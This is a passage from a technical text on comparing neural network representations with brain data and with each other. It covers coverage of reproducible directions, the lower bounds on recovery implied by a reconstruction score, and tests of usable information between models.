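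### Which parts of the target a prediction recovers

Two sources with the same score may recover different parts of the target. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) look for such differences in brain scans of eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times. They first find the directions of a person's brain responses that one half of the trials can predict from the other half. For each source, they then compute the subspace that its predictions span. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace and u is a reproducible direction of length 1, then

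coverage of u = ‖Qᵀu‖²

This is 1 if the direction lies entirely within the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular. It differs from Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score, which describes the data used to fit a map.

Nakamura and colleagues compared trained vision networks with untrained networks of the same architecture. In 29 pairs, the two networks' prediction accuracies differed by at most 0.01. But in 23 of these pairs, their average coverage of the ten most reproducible directions differed by more than it usually does between two human brains that predict equally well. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of the 23, a clear effect of training that was not visible in prediction accuracy.

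Coverage measures only whether a source's predictions can vary along each direction, not how accurate they are. Nakamura and colleagues therefore treat high coverage as evidence about one brain region, one dataset and one type of map, not as proof that a whole model is brain-like. Repeated trials would be uninformative for comparing two neural networks, but one could define the reproducible directions as those that retrained copies of the target predict well.

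### When a high score is still evidence

A high reconstruction score does limit how much can be missing. The error along one direction cannot exceed the total error, so if a direction holds a share v of the target's variance,

share of that direction recovered ≥ 1 − (1 − FVE) / v

A map with an FVE of 0.95 must recover at least 90% of a direction that holds half the variance, but it could entirely miss a direction that holds 5%. With an FVE of 0.99, it must recover at least 80% of the smaller direction too. These limits depend on the raw FVE rather than its ratio to the ceiling. An FVE of 0.60 with a ceiling of 0.65 is 92% of the ceiling, yet the map could entirely miss any direction that holds up to 40% of the variance.

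High-variance features are also often important. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the easy property in their experiments has a causal role in the network's behaviour, and that networks trained on both properties resemble those trained on the easy one because they share part of their computation. A high score can therefore be good evidence that two models share some of their computation, though not that they share all of it.

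Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that two representations containing exactly the same information about the input can support every task computed from that input equally well. Equal performance on a task does not show that two models contain the same information, because they may discard different irrelevant details. The theorem requires each representation to contain everything in the other, so a high score in one direction is not enough. For example, a layer's input always predicts its output, but the output may have lost information. For imperfect matches, they recommend feeding mapped activations into the other model's output layers and dividing the resulting accuracy by that model's normal accuracy, then repeating this in the other direction and taking the lower ratio.

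A high score is also stronger evidence of similarity when dissimilar models could not easily have reached it. Using a simple map makes it harder for them to do so, as the trade-off found by Avitan and Golan suggests. Varied held-out data help to exclude correspondences that hold only for one kind of text, like those behind the fall from 0.48 to −1.94 in the maps of Armstrong and colleagues. A low floor rules out the possibility that the input or an untrained network would have done as well. In the example with two inputs, a floor computed from the raw inputs would have been 2/3, which would have shown that a score of 2/3 was not evidence that the source solves the task.
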